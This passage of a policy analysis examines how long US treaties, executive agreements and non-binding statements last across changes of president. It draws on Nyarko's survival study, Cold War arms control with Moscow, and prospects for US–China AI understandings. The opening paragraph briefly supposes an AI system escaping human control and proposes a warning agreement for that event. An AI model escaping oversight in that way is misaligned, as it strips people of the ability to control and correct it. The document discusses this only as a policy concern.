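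If Congress writes the chip controls into law, Trump and his successors will have less to offer China. Beijing could then lose interest in the talks. But the law could also help the talks, because Chinese negotiators would have less reason to withhold cooperation on safety in the hope of a concession the president could no longer make. Either way, the agreements most likely to survive American chip policy are those China wants even with the controls in place, such as an agreement to give warning when an AI system escapes human control.

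## Does the legal form of a US commitment decide how long it lasts?

Legal form makes some difference to how long a US commitment lasts. American treaties last longer on average than executive agreements, perhaps mainly because the Senate approves commitments that few people want to break. Legal constraint is probably not the reason, since a president can usually leave either without asking Congress. A non-binding statement, like those from Woodside and Lima, is even easier for a new president to abandon.

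The legal form of Biden's domestic AI policies did little to predict which ones Trump kept, but that finding rests on only a few cases. Records of US commitments to other countries cover thousands of agreements.

### How a president leaves

A president can drop a non-binding statement by doing nothing, since no notice, vote or announcement is required. The Woodside talks lapsed in this way.

Most binding international agreements set out how a country may withdraw, usually by giving notice. The Open Skies Treaty, which let the United States and Russia fly over each other's territory to ease tensions, required at least six months' notice, according to Brookings. The Constitution doesn't specify who may end a treaty. According to *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, the executive branch believes it can withdraw without the approval of Congress or the Senate, as long as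 it respects international law. The Supreme Court has never explicitly endorsed that view, but presidents have long acted on it, and the standard American reference works on foreign relations law accept it.

Congress tried to slow a US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The defence authorisation act for 2020 required the president to notify Congress 120 days before giving official notice of leaving. Trump's Justice Department rejected the requirement as an unconstitutional intrusion on the president's powers, and Brookings notes that the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

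Executive agreements have the same kind of exit terms but differ in domestic law. If a president made the agreement alone, a successor can end it alone. If it rests on a statute, the successor may be able to withdraw from the agreement but cannot repeal the statute. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008) that agreements backed by Congress can be more durable than treaties. When a president leaves a treaty, its direct effect in American law ends, while the statute behind an executive agreement stays in force. She accepted that the difference was subtle.

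Such a statute could keep a tariff low after the president had left a trade agreement, but it could not make Chinese officials attend a meeting, and Congress might not be able to make American officials attend either. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* reports the Justice Department's view that laws dictating the "time, scope, or objectives" of international negotiations can be unconstitutional. A law ordering the president to discuss AI with China every November would face that objection. Congress has more freedom with the nuclear promise, because it can write rules for American forces, as it did in section 1638.

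Congress did intervene in one important non-binding deal, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Taylor (2019), who worked as a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, describes how this happened in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. Members of Congress felt the issue belonged to them because they believed their sanctions had brought Iran into negotiations. The committee's chairman, Bob Corker, pushed through a law that gave Congress time to review the deal and possibly vote on it. But the law did not stop Trump from abandoning the deal in 2018.

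Congress seldom goes even that far. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, observes that Congress sometimes complains and intervenes in small ways, but has mostly delegated its authority and watched presidents use it.

### Counting 7,966 agreements

If presidents can leave treaties so easily, treaties might last no longer than executive agreements. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested this in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), using 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012.

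The State Department publishes a yearly list of the agreements it considers to be in force, and a companion guide records which ones were dropped since the previous year. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it left the list. The guide also gives a Senate document number for each treaty, which Nyarko used to separate treaties from executive agreements. About 400 of the agreements, or 5%, were treaties. About a fifth of all the agreements ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

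Most of the agreements were still in force when the data stopped, so nobody knew how long they would eventually last. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts each of those patients as having lived at least that long. Nyarko applied the method to agreements, using the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT)

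Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement ends at age t, given that it has lasted until then. The baseline risk, h₀(t), can rise or fall as agreements get older. T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and a negative β means that treaties are less likely to end. The full model adds similar terms for other things that might affect the risk.

Those other terms matter because presidents use treaties much more for some subjects than for others. Treaties make up 94% of extradition agreements but only 1% of defence agreements. If extradition agreements last longer than others, treaties would look durable even if their legal form had no effect. Nyarko therefore controlled for the subject, the partner country and the president who signed. Other versions of the model also controlled for divided government and for either how many Senate seats the president's party held or how reliably the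 parties voted together. Treaties still lasted longer in every version.

The State Department's list also does not show which executive agreements Congress had authorised and which the president made alone. Earlier research estimated that presidents made 5% to 6% of all agreements alone. Nyarko therefore assumed that the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, were the ones presidents had made alone, and left them out. That should have made the remaining executive agreements look unusually durable, but treaties still outlasted them.

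Nyarko's main finding is that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of having ended by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty. The typical agreement combines the most common values in the data, which makes it a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Almost no defence agreements are treaties, so the treaty in this comparison is largely hypothetical.

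The headline figure for executive agreements is probably also a little too high. Nyarko gives a second pair of figures for the same two agreements, 40% and 14%. The two pairs are consistent if the headline figures are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the years as if an agreement could end more than once. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, and one of 0.15 to 14%. The executive agreement's chance of ending was therefore more likely about 40%.

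These figures are easier to apply to a change of president if we assume that an agreement faces the same risk of ending every year. If that risk is r, the chance that the agreement lasts 30 years is (1 − r)³⁰. A 50% chance of lasting 30 years therefore implies a yearly risk of about 2.3%, and an 85% chance implies about 0.5%.

| Agreement | Chance of ending within 30 years | Yearly risk | Risk over a four-year term |
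|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 15% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Executive agreement, headline figure | 50% | 2.3% | 9% |
| Executive agreement, lower figure | 40% | 1.7% | 7% |

By either figure, most executive agreements last through a presidential term, so a foreign government that signs one with the United States can reasonably expect it to be in force four years later.

However, the yearly risk is not constant. An agreement with a five-year term is unlikely to end in its third year and quite likely to end in its fifth. The risk may also jump when a new president takes office, but Nyarko did not measure this. The 9% also includes agreements that expired, that the two countries replaced or that the other country left, so it is not the chance that a new president will withdraw from an agreement.

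The average also covers thousands of routine arrangements that incoming presidents don't know about. Presidents choose to attack prominent agreements that their opponents made, so the risk for one of those could be many times higher than the average.

The State Department's list contains only binding agreements, so Nyarko's data could not include anything like Woodside or Lima. Non-binding statements may well be even less durable than executive agreements, but Nyarko's study does not provide evidence for this.

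### Is a long life a sign of strength?

The American Journal of International Law published responses to Nyarko in an online symposium in May 2019. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Koremenos objected that an agreement can end because it worked. Koremenos compared this to a broken leg. Patients stop going to hospital when the leg has healed, and nobody calls that a failure.

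Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with farm goods. Each was temporary, and the goods and quantities changed as markets did. Nyarko's method would treat agreements like these as short-lived, although the two governments' cooperation was quite durable. Koremenos makes a similar point about the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African exporters expected to grow. They could agree only because the deal would expire and they could bargain again, which they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

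These examples support a more general theory that when governments can't predict how a deal will work out, an end date makes them more willing to sign it and keep to it. Koremenos tested this on 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable subjects and to have an end date. Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant each agreement to last, so some of the gap he found between treaties and executive agreements may reflect those intentions.

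AI is unusually hard to predict, so if Koremenos is right, a US–China agreement that ran for two years and had to be renewed might do more than a permanent one, even though it would look weaker in Nyarko's data. But both governments would have to agree to renew it, and a hostile administration could let it expire without anyone having to take the blame for ending it.

A promise can also last because it requires very little. Koremenos thinks the coffee agreements committed the United States to more than did the international convention against racial discrimination, a permanent treaty that required little change in American behaviour. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, adds that the State Department's list can include agreements that governments ignore or violate, which he calls "zombie pacts". The Lima sentence could likewise last for decades without changing anything.

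Nyarko prefers to explain the gap by what a treaty reveals about the president's intentions. Winning over two thirds of the Senate is hard, so presidents will attempt it only for promises they mean to keep. If so, treaties should have their greatest advantage when the president has the least support in the Senate. Nyarko found a small difference in that direction. Treaties cut the risk that an agreement would end by about 73% when presidents had weak Senate support and about 69% when they had stronger support. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

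The explanation also doesn't fully cover a change of president. A hard-won treaty may show that the president who signed it is serious, but it is no evidence of what the next president intends. The Senate vote is better evidence, because two-thirds support includes members of both parties, which makes the next president's party less likely to want to break the promise.

Presidents also don't always choose the legal form. Swaine points out that senators sometimes insist on a treaty, either to protect their own powers or to make an agreement harder to conclude. Swaine re-examined the arms control cases that scholars cite as proof that foreign governments demand treaties, and found that American senators had demanded them instead. A treaty is therefore harder to interpret as a deliberate signal to the other side.

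Taylor shows how the Senate's choices could produce Nyarko's result by themselves. In December 2012, a UN convention on the rights of disabled people won only 61 of the 67 Senate votes it needed, after home-schooling activists campaigned against it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then concentrated on treaties it thought could pass unanimously, and staff tried to keep outside groups from noticing them. Over the next six years it got 17 through, on subjects such as fisheries, extradition and maritime boundaries. Treaties like these would probably survive a change of president in any legal form, because almost nobody objects to them.

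The Obama administration made the Iran deal non-binding because a treaty would certainly have failed. Taylor calls it "seemingly ironic" that narrow and obscure matters can become treaties while the most important ones end up less binding and less durable. Taylor's cases come from after 2012, so they can't directly explain Nyarko's data. But the two-thirds rule was the same before 2012, and Nyarko controls for an agreement's subject but not for how controversial it was.

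Selection is therefore probably a large part of why treaties last. Nyarko showed that the gap is real and that neither subject matter nor the balance of seats in the Senate explains it. But turning a given promise into a treaty would probably cut its risk of ending by much less than 70%. The Woodside understanding had so little support among American politicians that it would very likely have failed in the Senate anyway.

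### New leaders with different supporters

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines changes of leader rather than the legal form of the commitment. It finds that non-democracies are more likely to break a military alliance when a new leader depends on different groups in society from the previous one. It finds no such effect in democracies.

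The move from Biden to Trump brought in a leader with different supporters, but on this evidence it should not have made the United States much more likely to break its alliances. One plausible reason is that in a democracy the legislature, courts and civil service can slow down a sharp change of policy.

An alliance is normally a written agreement with terms, and breaking one is a public act that allies and legislators notice. The AI talks had little of that protection, because Trump's officials could drop them without violating anything. The finding about democracies is reassuring for formal American commitments, but it doesn't tell us much about understandings loose enough to lapse without a breach.

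### Promises that nobody had to count

Non-binding US commitments have become much more common. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) assembled two databases containing more than 3,000 US examples in total. The two main types are joint statements or communiqués and formal non-binding agreements between a US department or agency and a foreign counterpart. They found that many of the most consequential US agreements of recent years were wholly or largely non-binding.

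Nonbinding agreements are attractive because they are quick to make and flexible, which the US government emphasised in a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission. But Hathaway's slides on *Nonbinding International Agreements* give one reason to prefer a binding text, which is that breaking it can damage a country's reputation and provoke penalties in return, even if no court will ever enforce it.

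For most of this history, the executive branch did not keep a central collection of its non-binding agreements or systematically report them to Congress, according to Bradley and colleagues. This makes it very hard to repeat Nyarko's study for non-binding agreements. Researchers can count how many of these agreements presidents made, but not easily how many their successors kept, because there was no yearly list from which lapsed agreements were removed.

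Congress closed part of this gap in 2022 by amending the Case–Zablocki Act, a 1972 law that requires administrations to send Congress their executive agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department began applying the new rules in October 2023, a month before Woodside. Every month, the department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of "qualifying" non-binding instruments and explain the president's legal authority to make them. It must also publish many of the texts online within about four months.

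A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. The State Department considers, among other things, how important it is to relations with the other country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and how much Congress and the public care about it. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

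### Would the AI understandings count?

All the AI understandings are probably important enough, because they matter to relations with China and the public is interested in them. It is harder to tell whether each one is an "instrument."

Woodside is the weakest candidate because its two readouts hardly overlap. Lima is harder to judge, since both of its readouts contain the nuclear sentence. The September 2026 package is the strongest candidate because its texts match closely. If officials wrote down how the incident channel should work, that document would be more likely to qualify than the public announcements.

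The agreement on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen could fall outside the reporting rules in two ways. First, it may exist only as a conversation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act requires the government to put binding oral agreements into writing, but has no explicit equivalent for non-binding ones. Second, the government could argue that the Defense Department's exemption covers it. That exemption does not automatically cover everything military, though, and the State Department has reported a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy under the same rules.

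The Congressional Research Service's other examples include a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and deals with several countries on accepting deported migrants. None is a US–China understanding on AI, but the Service discusses only a selection, so their absence doesn't show that the State Department left such understandings out.

Any one of four members of Congress could help settle the matter by using their right to ask for whatever Bessent and He Lifeng put on paper about the incident channel. One of the four, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked in writing in April 2025 for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the administration included the diplomatic notes in its next monthly report.

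Sending the text to Congress would not protect the commitment, because "transparency is not the same as consent", as the Cato Institute puts it. For every non-binding instrument it has reported so far, the State Department has relied only on the president's own constitutional authority, which passes in full to the next president. The reporting duties apply when an instrument is made or takes effect, and the Congressional Research Service describes no duty to report that a president has stopped honouring one.

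A report could still be useful, because a published text would at least let a new president's staff see what the last administration had promised and let members of Congress ask what had happened to those promises.

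## Which arms control agreements with Moscow outlasted the presidents who made them?

Of the eleven main agreements in the table below, eight took effect and lasted through at least two later US presidents. Only the 1963 emergency hotline and the 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests are clearly still in operation. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

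Washington and Moscow distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, yet they made agreements about dangerous technology for almost fifty years. For each agreement, the table counts the later presidents who left office while it was still in force or the United States was still observing it. It counts Trump once, for his first term.

| Agreement | Form | US president who made it | Later presidents who kept it | What happened |
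|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Executive agreement | Kennedy | 11 | Still in place |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 (missile defences) | Treaty | Nixon | 5 | George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Treaty, in force only from 1990 | Nixon | 9 | Still in force |
| SALT II, 1979 (long-range missiles and bombers) | Treaty, never ratified | Carter | 0 | Reagan observed its limits until 1986 |
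| INF Treaty, 1987 (medium-range missiles) | Treaty | Reagan | 4 | Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 (long-range weapons) | Treaty | George H. W. Bush | 2 | Expired in December 2009 |
| Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Parallel unilateral commitments | George H. W. Bush | At least 3 | Russian officials later denied any obligation |
| Open Skies, 1992 (observation flights) | Treaty | George H. W. Bush | 3 | Trump withdrew in 2020 |
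| START II, 1993 (long-range weapons) | Treaty, never in force | George H. W. Bush | 1 | Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 (long-range weapons) | Treaty | George W. Bush | 0 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 (long-range weapons) | Treaty | Obama | 2 | Expired in February 2026 |

Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements on average, but the hotline, an executive agreement, has lasted longer than most of the treaties in this table. The two countries also observed the Threshold Test Ban for years before the Senate approved it.

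### The hotline

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line, nicknamed the red telephone, carried typed messages. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Later governments added satellite links, fax and email.

No president has had much reason to give up the hotline with Moscow. It doesn't limit any weapon, it costs little, and it is most useful when relations are at their worst. Operators at both ends exchange regular test messages, so the line stays open unless somebody decides to close it. The AI talks that began in Geneva, by contrast, needed somebody to arrange every meeting.

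The AI incident channel could stay open for the same reasons. But the hotline's long life is weaker evidence that anyone would use the AI channel in time, because leaders can use the hotline for whatever they consider urgent, while the AI channel still has no agreed definition of an incident.

### Why Reagan kept limits he had condemned

SALT II set limits on long-range missiles and bombers, including a combined cap of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles. Carter signed the treaty in June 1979 and asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Reagan campaigned against it and never tried to ratify it. But in May 1982 he decided not to "undercut" SALT II or the expired SALT I agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security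 Planning Group Meeting*.

His advisers argued about this policy on 3 June 1985. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Secretary of State George Shultz said the limits worked to America's advantage because Moscow, with production lines already open, could expand faster if both sides dropped the ceilings. Other officials raised the likely reaction of allies and the need to keep Congress paying for new missiles. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said keeping or scrapping the old weapons in question would make little difference to the outcome of a war. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to replace what he called a "fatally flawed and unratified treaty" with a purely American policy of restraint.

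The Navy was adding new Trident submarines and had to retire older launchers to stay within the limits. The immediate step was to give up one ageing submarine. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the meeting that this was the only real decision and that the rest was a matter of how to "fashion the words". Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answer yet. A week later he chose to dismantle the submarine.

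By the spring of 1986, staying within the limit was about to get harder. Gregg and Watson, in *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Vice President Bush that the Navy had two more old submarines to scrap. After that, the United States would have nothing obsolete left to offset its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, and the armed forces would have to cut up "perfectly good systems" to stay within the limit.

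On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop basing its decisions on SALT II. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he blamed Soviet violations, including a forbidden new missile and a radar at Krasnoyarsk. He also complained that the treaty permitted a build-up, because it allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. Retiring two submarines kept the country in "technical compliance" for a few more months, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and the State Department's historians say the United States stopped observing the treaty at the end of that year.

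Reagan had made much the same accusations in June 1985 and kept the limits anyway. The Soviet violations gave him a reason to stop observing them, but the supply of old submarines better explains the timing. SALT II lasted under a president who opposed it because its ceilings were loose, his generals found them tolerable, and compliance mostly meant scrapping weapons already near the end of their service lives.

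Reagan also didn't have to endorse the treaty. He called his policy "interim restraint", and Gregg and Watson noted that declining to undercut a treaty was "not the same as abiding" by it. Trump did something similar when he kept CAISI under its new name and reopened talks with Beijing without mentioning Woodside. Presidents may find it easier to keep an inherited commitment when they can present it as their own.

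The Threshold Test Ban also took effect in practice long before it did in law. The treaty, which Nixon signed in July 1974, bans underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. In 1976 each government said it would respect the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. The Reagan administration doubted that American instruments could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, so the two sides negotiated better methods. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in 1990 (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018, *The Ratification Premium*).

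The Lima understanding has also not required either country to give anything up so far. The end of SALT II suggests that Lima would be at risk if keeping it meant giving up something the armed forces wanted.

### Why ratified treaties still fell

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Its supporters feared that a country with strong defences might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, and five later presidents kept it. The treaty prohibited the national missile defence that George W. Bush wanted against countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002.

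Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also ended START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had ratified START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survive, and it abandoned START II the day after the United States left. Linking agreements can discourage a president from leaving one of them, but it also means that leaving one can end the other.

The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended after a dispute about cheating. It was the first US–Soviet nuclear agreement with intrusive inspections and real reductions (Koch, 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Moscow denied. Obama stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump withdrew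 in August 2019. He also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

This is one of the clearer cases in which a change of president mattered, since Obama and Trump responded differently to much the same violation. But Trump could hardly have used the violation to justify his response if Russia had kept to the treaty.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, after his administration accused Russia of obstructing observation flights. Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but as president he decided not to rejoin because he also thought Russia was violating the treaty. Russia left in December 2021. A US withdrawal may therefore last even if the next president supported the agreement.

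Senate approval did not protect these treaties for long once a president had a strong reason to leave them. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew the United States from it three decades later.

### What the end of the Soviet Union did

The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 tested its agreements far more severely than an election could have. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START I that July. Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, but some of the missiles START I limited were now outside Russia, in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992, those three countries and Russia signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all of them parties to the treaty. START I entered into force in December 1994, more than three years after it was signed.

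In 1997 Clinton's negotiators signed a memorandum naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Some Republican senators argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Their argument did not end the treaty, but it let opponents question the treaty's validity without waiting for a president to withdraw.

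The 1991 cuts in short-range nuclear weapons were parallel unilateral commitments with no treaty text. After a failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who controlled Soviet warheads, especially small, easily moved ones. On 27 September Bush said he would withdraw all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from Europe, about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads, and destroy them. He also took nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but was ready to make most of the cuts alone. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later.

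Gorbachev resigned on 25 December. On 29 January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, reaffirmed many of Gorbachev's pledges and made some more specific, promising to destroy a third of Russia's short-range naval warheads and half of its air-defence warheads. This may be the most impressive reaffirmation in the record, because Yeltsin was repeating the promises of a rival who had led a different country. He also announced extra measures on long-range weapons. These reductions saved money, and Koch thinks Russia's severe economic problems were probably the main reason for them.

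The understanding weakened as Russia recovered. At first the two governments exchanged detailed reports on what they had done, but the Russian reports became less informative and the exchanges eventually stopped. The two sides had also interpreted Gorbachev's promise to move some warheads to "central storage" differently. Many American observers took the phrase to mean storage well away from military bases, but it seems to have meant only that a central directorate of the defence ministry would control the warheads. The phrase "human control" in the Lima readouts could cause a similar misunderstanding.

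According to Koch, several Russian officials had denied by 2018 that the initiatives were still a political obligation, and many reportedly saw them as a reminder of a time when Russia was weak. The United States still considered itself committed. A government that makes a promise because it is weak or short of money may stop honouring it when conditions improve, whoever is in charge.

However, the warheads already destroyed did not return to the arsenal. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later, and Koch gives the initiatives much of the credit. Everyone Koch interviewed considered them a success, whatever Russia did afterwards. Bush's opening speech also proposed a formal agreement on multiple-warhead missiles, which, unlike the initiatives, needed Moscow's consent. That proposal led to START II, which never took effect.

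Fuhrmann and Early argue in *Following START* that no explanation of the cuts is complete without Bush himself. They find that the case best fits prospect theory, a psychological theory which holds, among other things, that people accept more risk when they are trying to avoid a loss. If Fuhrmann and Early are right, a government can't count on having a president who will make this kind of offer, even though later presidents may keep to it.

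### What a fixed end date does

Unlike an open-ended agreement, one with an end date lapses unless the parties act. START I ran for 15 years and expired in December 2009. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had hoped to have a replacement ready, but they did not sign New START until April 2010, and it took effect only in February 2011. For 14 months the two countries had no inspections of each other's long-range forces under a START treaty, though they said they would keep to the spirit of the old one. Both governments wanted a successor, and the deadline probably helped them finish it, as Koremenos's theory of end dates would predict.

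New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It ran for ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more without another Senate vote. Trump had not agreed an extension when he left office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. Biden and Putin quickly extended it for the full five years. The treaty narrowly survived because its expiry date happened to fall just after a change of president.

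Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic, and the two governments then stopped exchanging data. The limits lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but most of the means of checking them had ended before then.

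Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Days before the treaty expired, Trump said "We'll just do a better agreement", as quoted in Averre's *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026). He wanted China to be part of it. Because the treaty expired, Trump did not have to withdraw from it.

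Events since then are not entirely clear. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In early August, when that period would have ended, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). By December there were still no negotiations.

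The best available account of the American weapons comes from Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, who is not a neutral source. In Vesti's *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026), he says Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles quickly and to refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

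Neither government appears to have announced exceeding the old limits. This could be deliberate restraint, or it could reflect how long it takes to load warheads and convert aircraft. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders can't easily tell which.

### A sentence from 1985

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen in November 2026 that announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps for limiting or managing their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). AI is not among the main points in its account.

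The three leaders also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first made that statement in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The statement has outlasted the INF Treaty, which took Reagan and Gorbachev far more effort to negotiate.

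Leaders can easily repeat the sentence because it doesn't require them to give anything up. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out that the 2022 statement went further because the five governments also declared their desire to make progress towards disarmament. The 2026 statement therefore passes the test of reaffirmation, even though the position behind it had weakened. If Trump or a later president repeats the Lima sentence to Xi, it will be worth checking whether the rest of the text has weakened too.

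### Do hawkish presidents make agreements that last?

Nixon and Reagan, who both had reputations as hawks, won their ratification votes easily. Carter never got a vote on SALT II, and Obama had to fight for New START. Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a formal model in which each politician judges military spending by this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

m is the share of the country's resources that goes to its armed forces, and f is the same share for the rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by g, the weight a politician gives to that competition, which is higher for hawks.

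Suppose the rival spends 10% of its resources on its forces. A dove with g = 0.4 would want to spend 10%, and a hawk with g = 0.9 would want to spend 20%. If the country is spending 20% now, the dove wants to cut even if the rival doesn't, while the hawk wants to cut only if the rival does. If the rival cut to 2.5%, for example, the hawk's preferred level would fall to 12.5%.

Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply. A hawk's signature reassures them because a hawk would not have signed without expecting compliance, whereas a dove might have. A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who knows the subject and has a tougher reputation, and that senator can ask for something in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a "ratification premium", and it is usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover.

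Kreps and colleagues test this on two pairs of agreements. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber in exchange for supporting SALT I, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter faced a harder bargain over SALT II, because Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year in real terms and Carter had asked for 3%. Carter announced about 4% in December 1979, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification. Reagan later claimed that SALT II had already been heading for defeat, but Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close to winning.

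The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty unanimously in 2003, although its verification provisions were very weak. Obama's New START was similar in many ways and had stronger verification, but it passed by only 71 votes to 26. To win those votes, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise American nuclear weapons.

The finding rests on only four cases, and the pairs do not match perfectly. For example, Russia invaded Georgia between the two later votes, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine. The model also cannot separate a hawk's distrust of Moscow from a Republican's wish to deny a Democratic president a victory. Across all the major treaties, the ratification rate under Democratic presidents was not significantly lower than under Republican ones.

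More importantly for durability, the finding is about whether an agreement gets approved, not whether later presidents keep it. Republican presidents signed all three treaties from which the United States withdrew, and later Republican presidents made those withdrawals. New START, which had by far the narrowest vote of the ratified treaties in the table, stayed in force throughout Trump's first term.

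Trump's commitment to AI dominance could still help the AI talks. His opponents would struggle to call him naive about China, and a Democratic successor could defend the talks by pointing out that Trump started them. But a dialogue or an incident channel does not need a Senate vote, so the advantage that Kreps and colleagues describe hardly applies unless a president wants a treaty.

A more dovish president might also find the premium awkward to offer. In the model, the rival does not react to it, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered. But for an AI agreement, the obvious way to reassure hawks in Congress would be to tighten chip controls, the measure Beijing objects to most.

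### What is different about AI

Arms control with Moscow relied on things that each side could count. Satellites could detect missile silos and submarines, and SALT II could set a limit that the 131st bomber would exceed. AI is harder to count, because a model is a file that people can copy and two similar-looking data centres may hold systems with very different abilities. Governments could count advanced chips or large data centres instead, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a limit could restrict AI much less by the next election than when the two sides agreed on it.

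The governments also owned the weapons they were limiting. Reagan could order the Navy to scrap a submarine, but private companies build the most advanced AI models in both countries. Kreps and colleagues observe that few interest groups get involved in arms control, whereas a president has to satisfy many more of them on trade. AI would probably be more like trade, because AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. The Lima understanding avoids this problem because governments own nuclear command systems.

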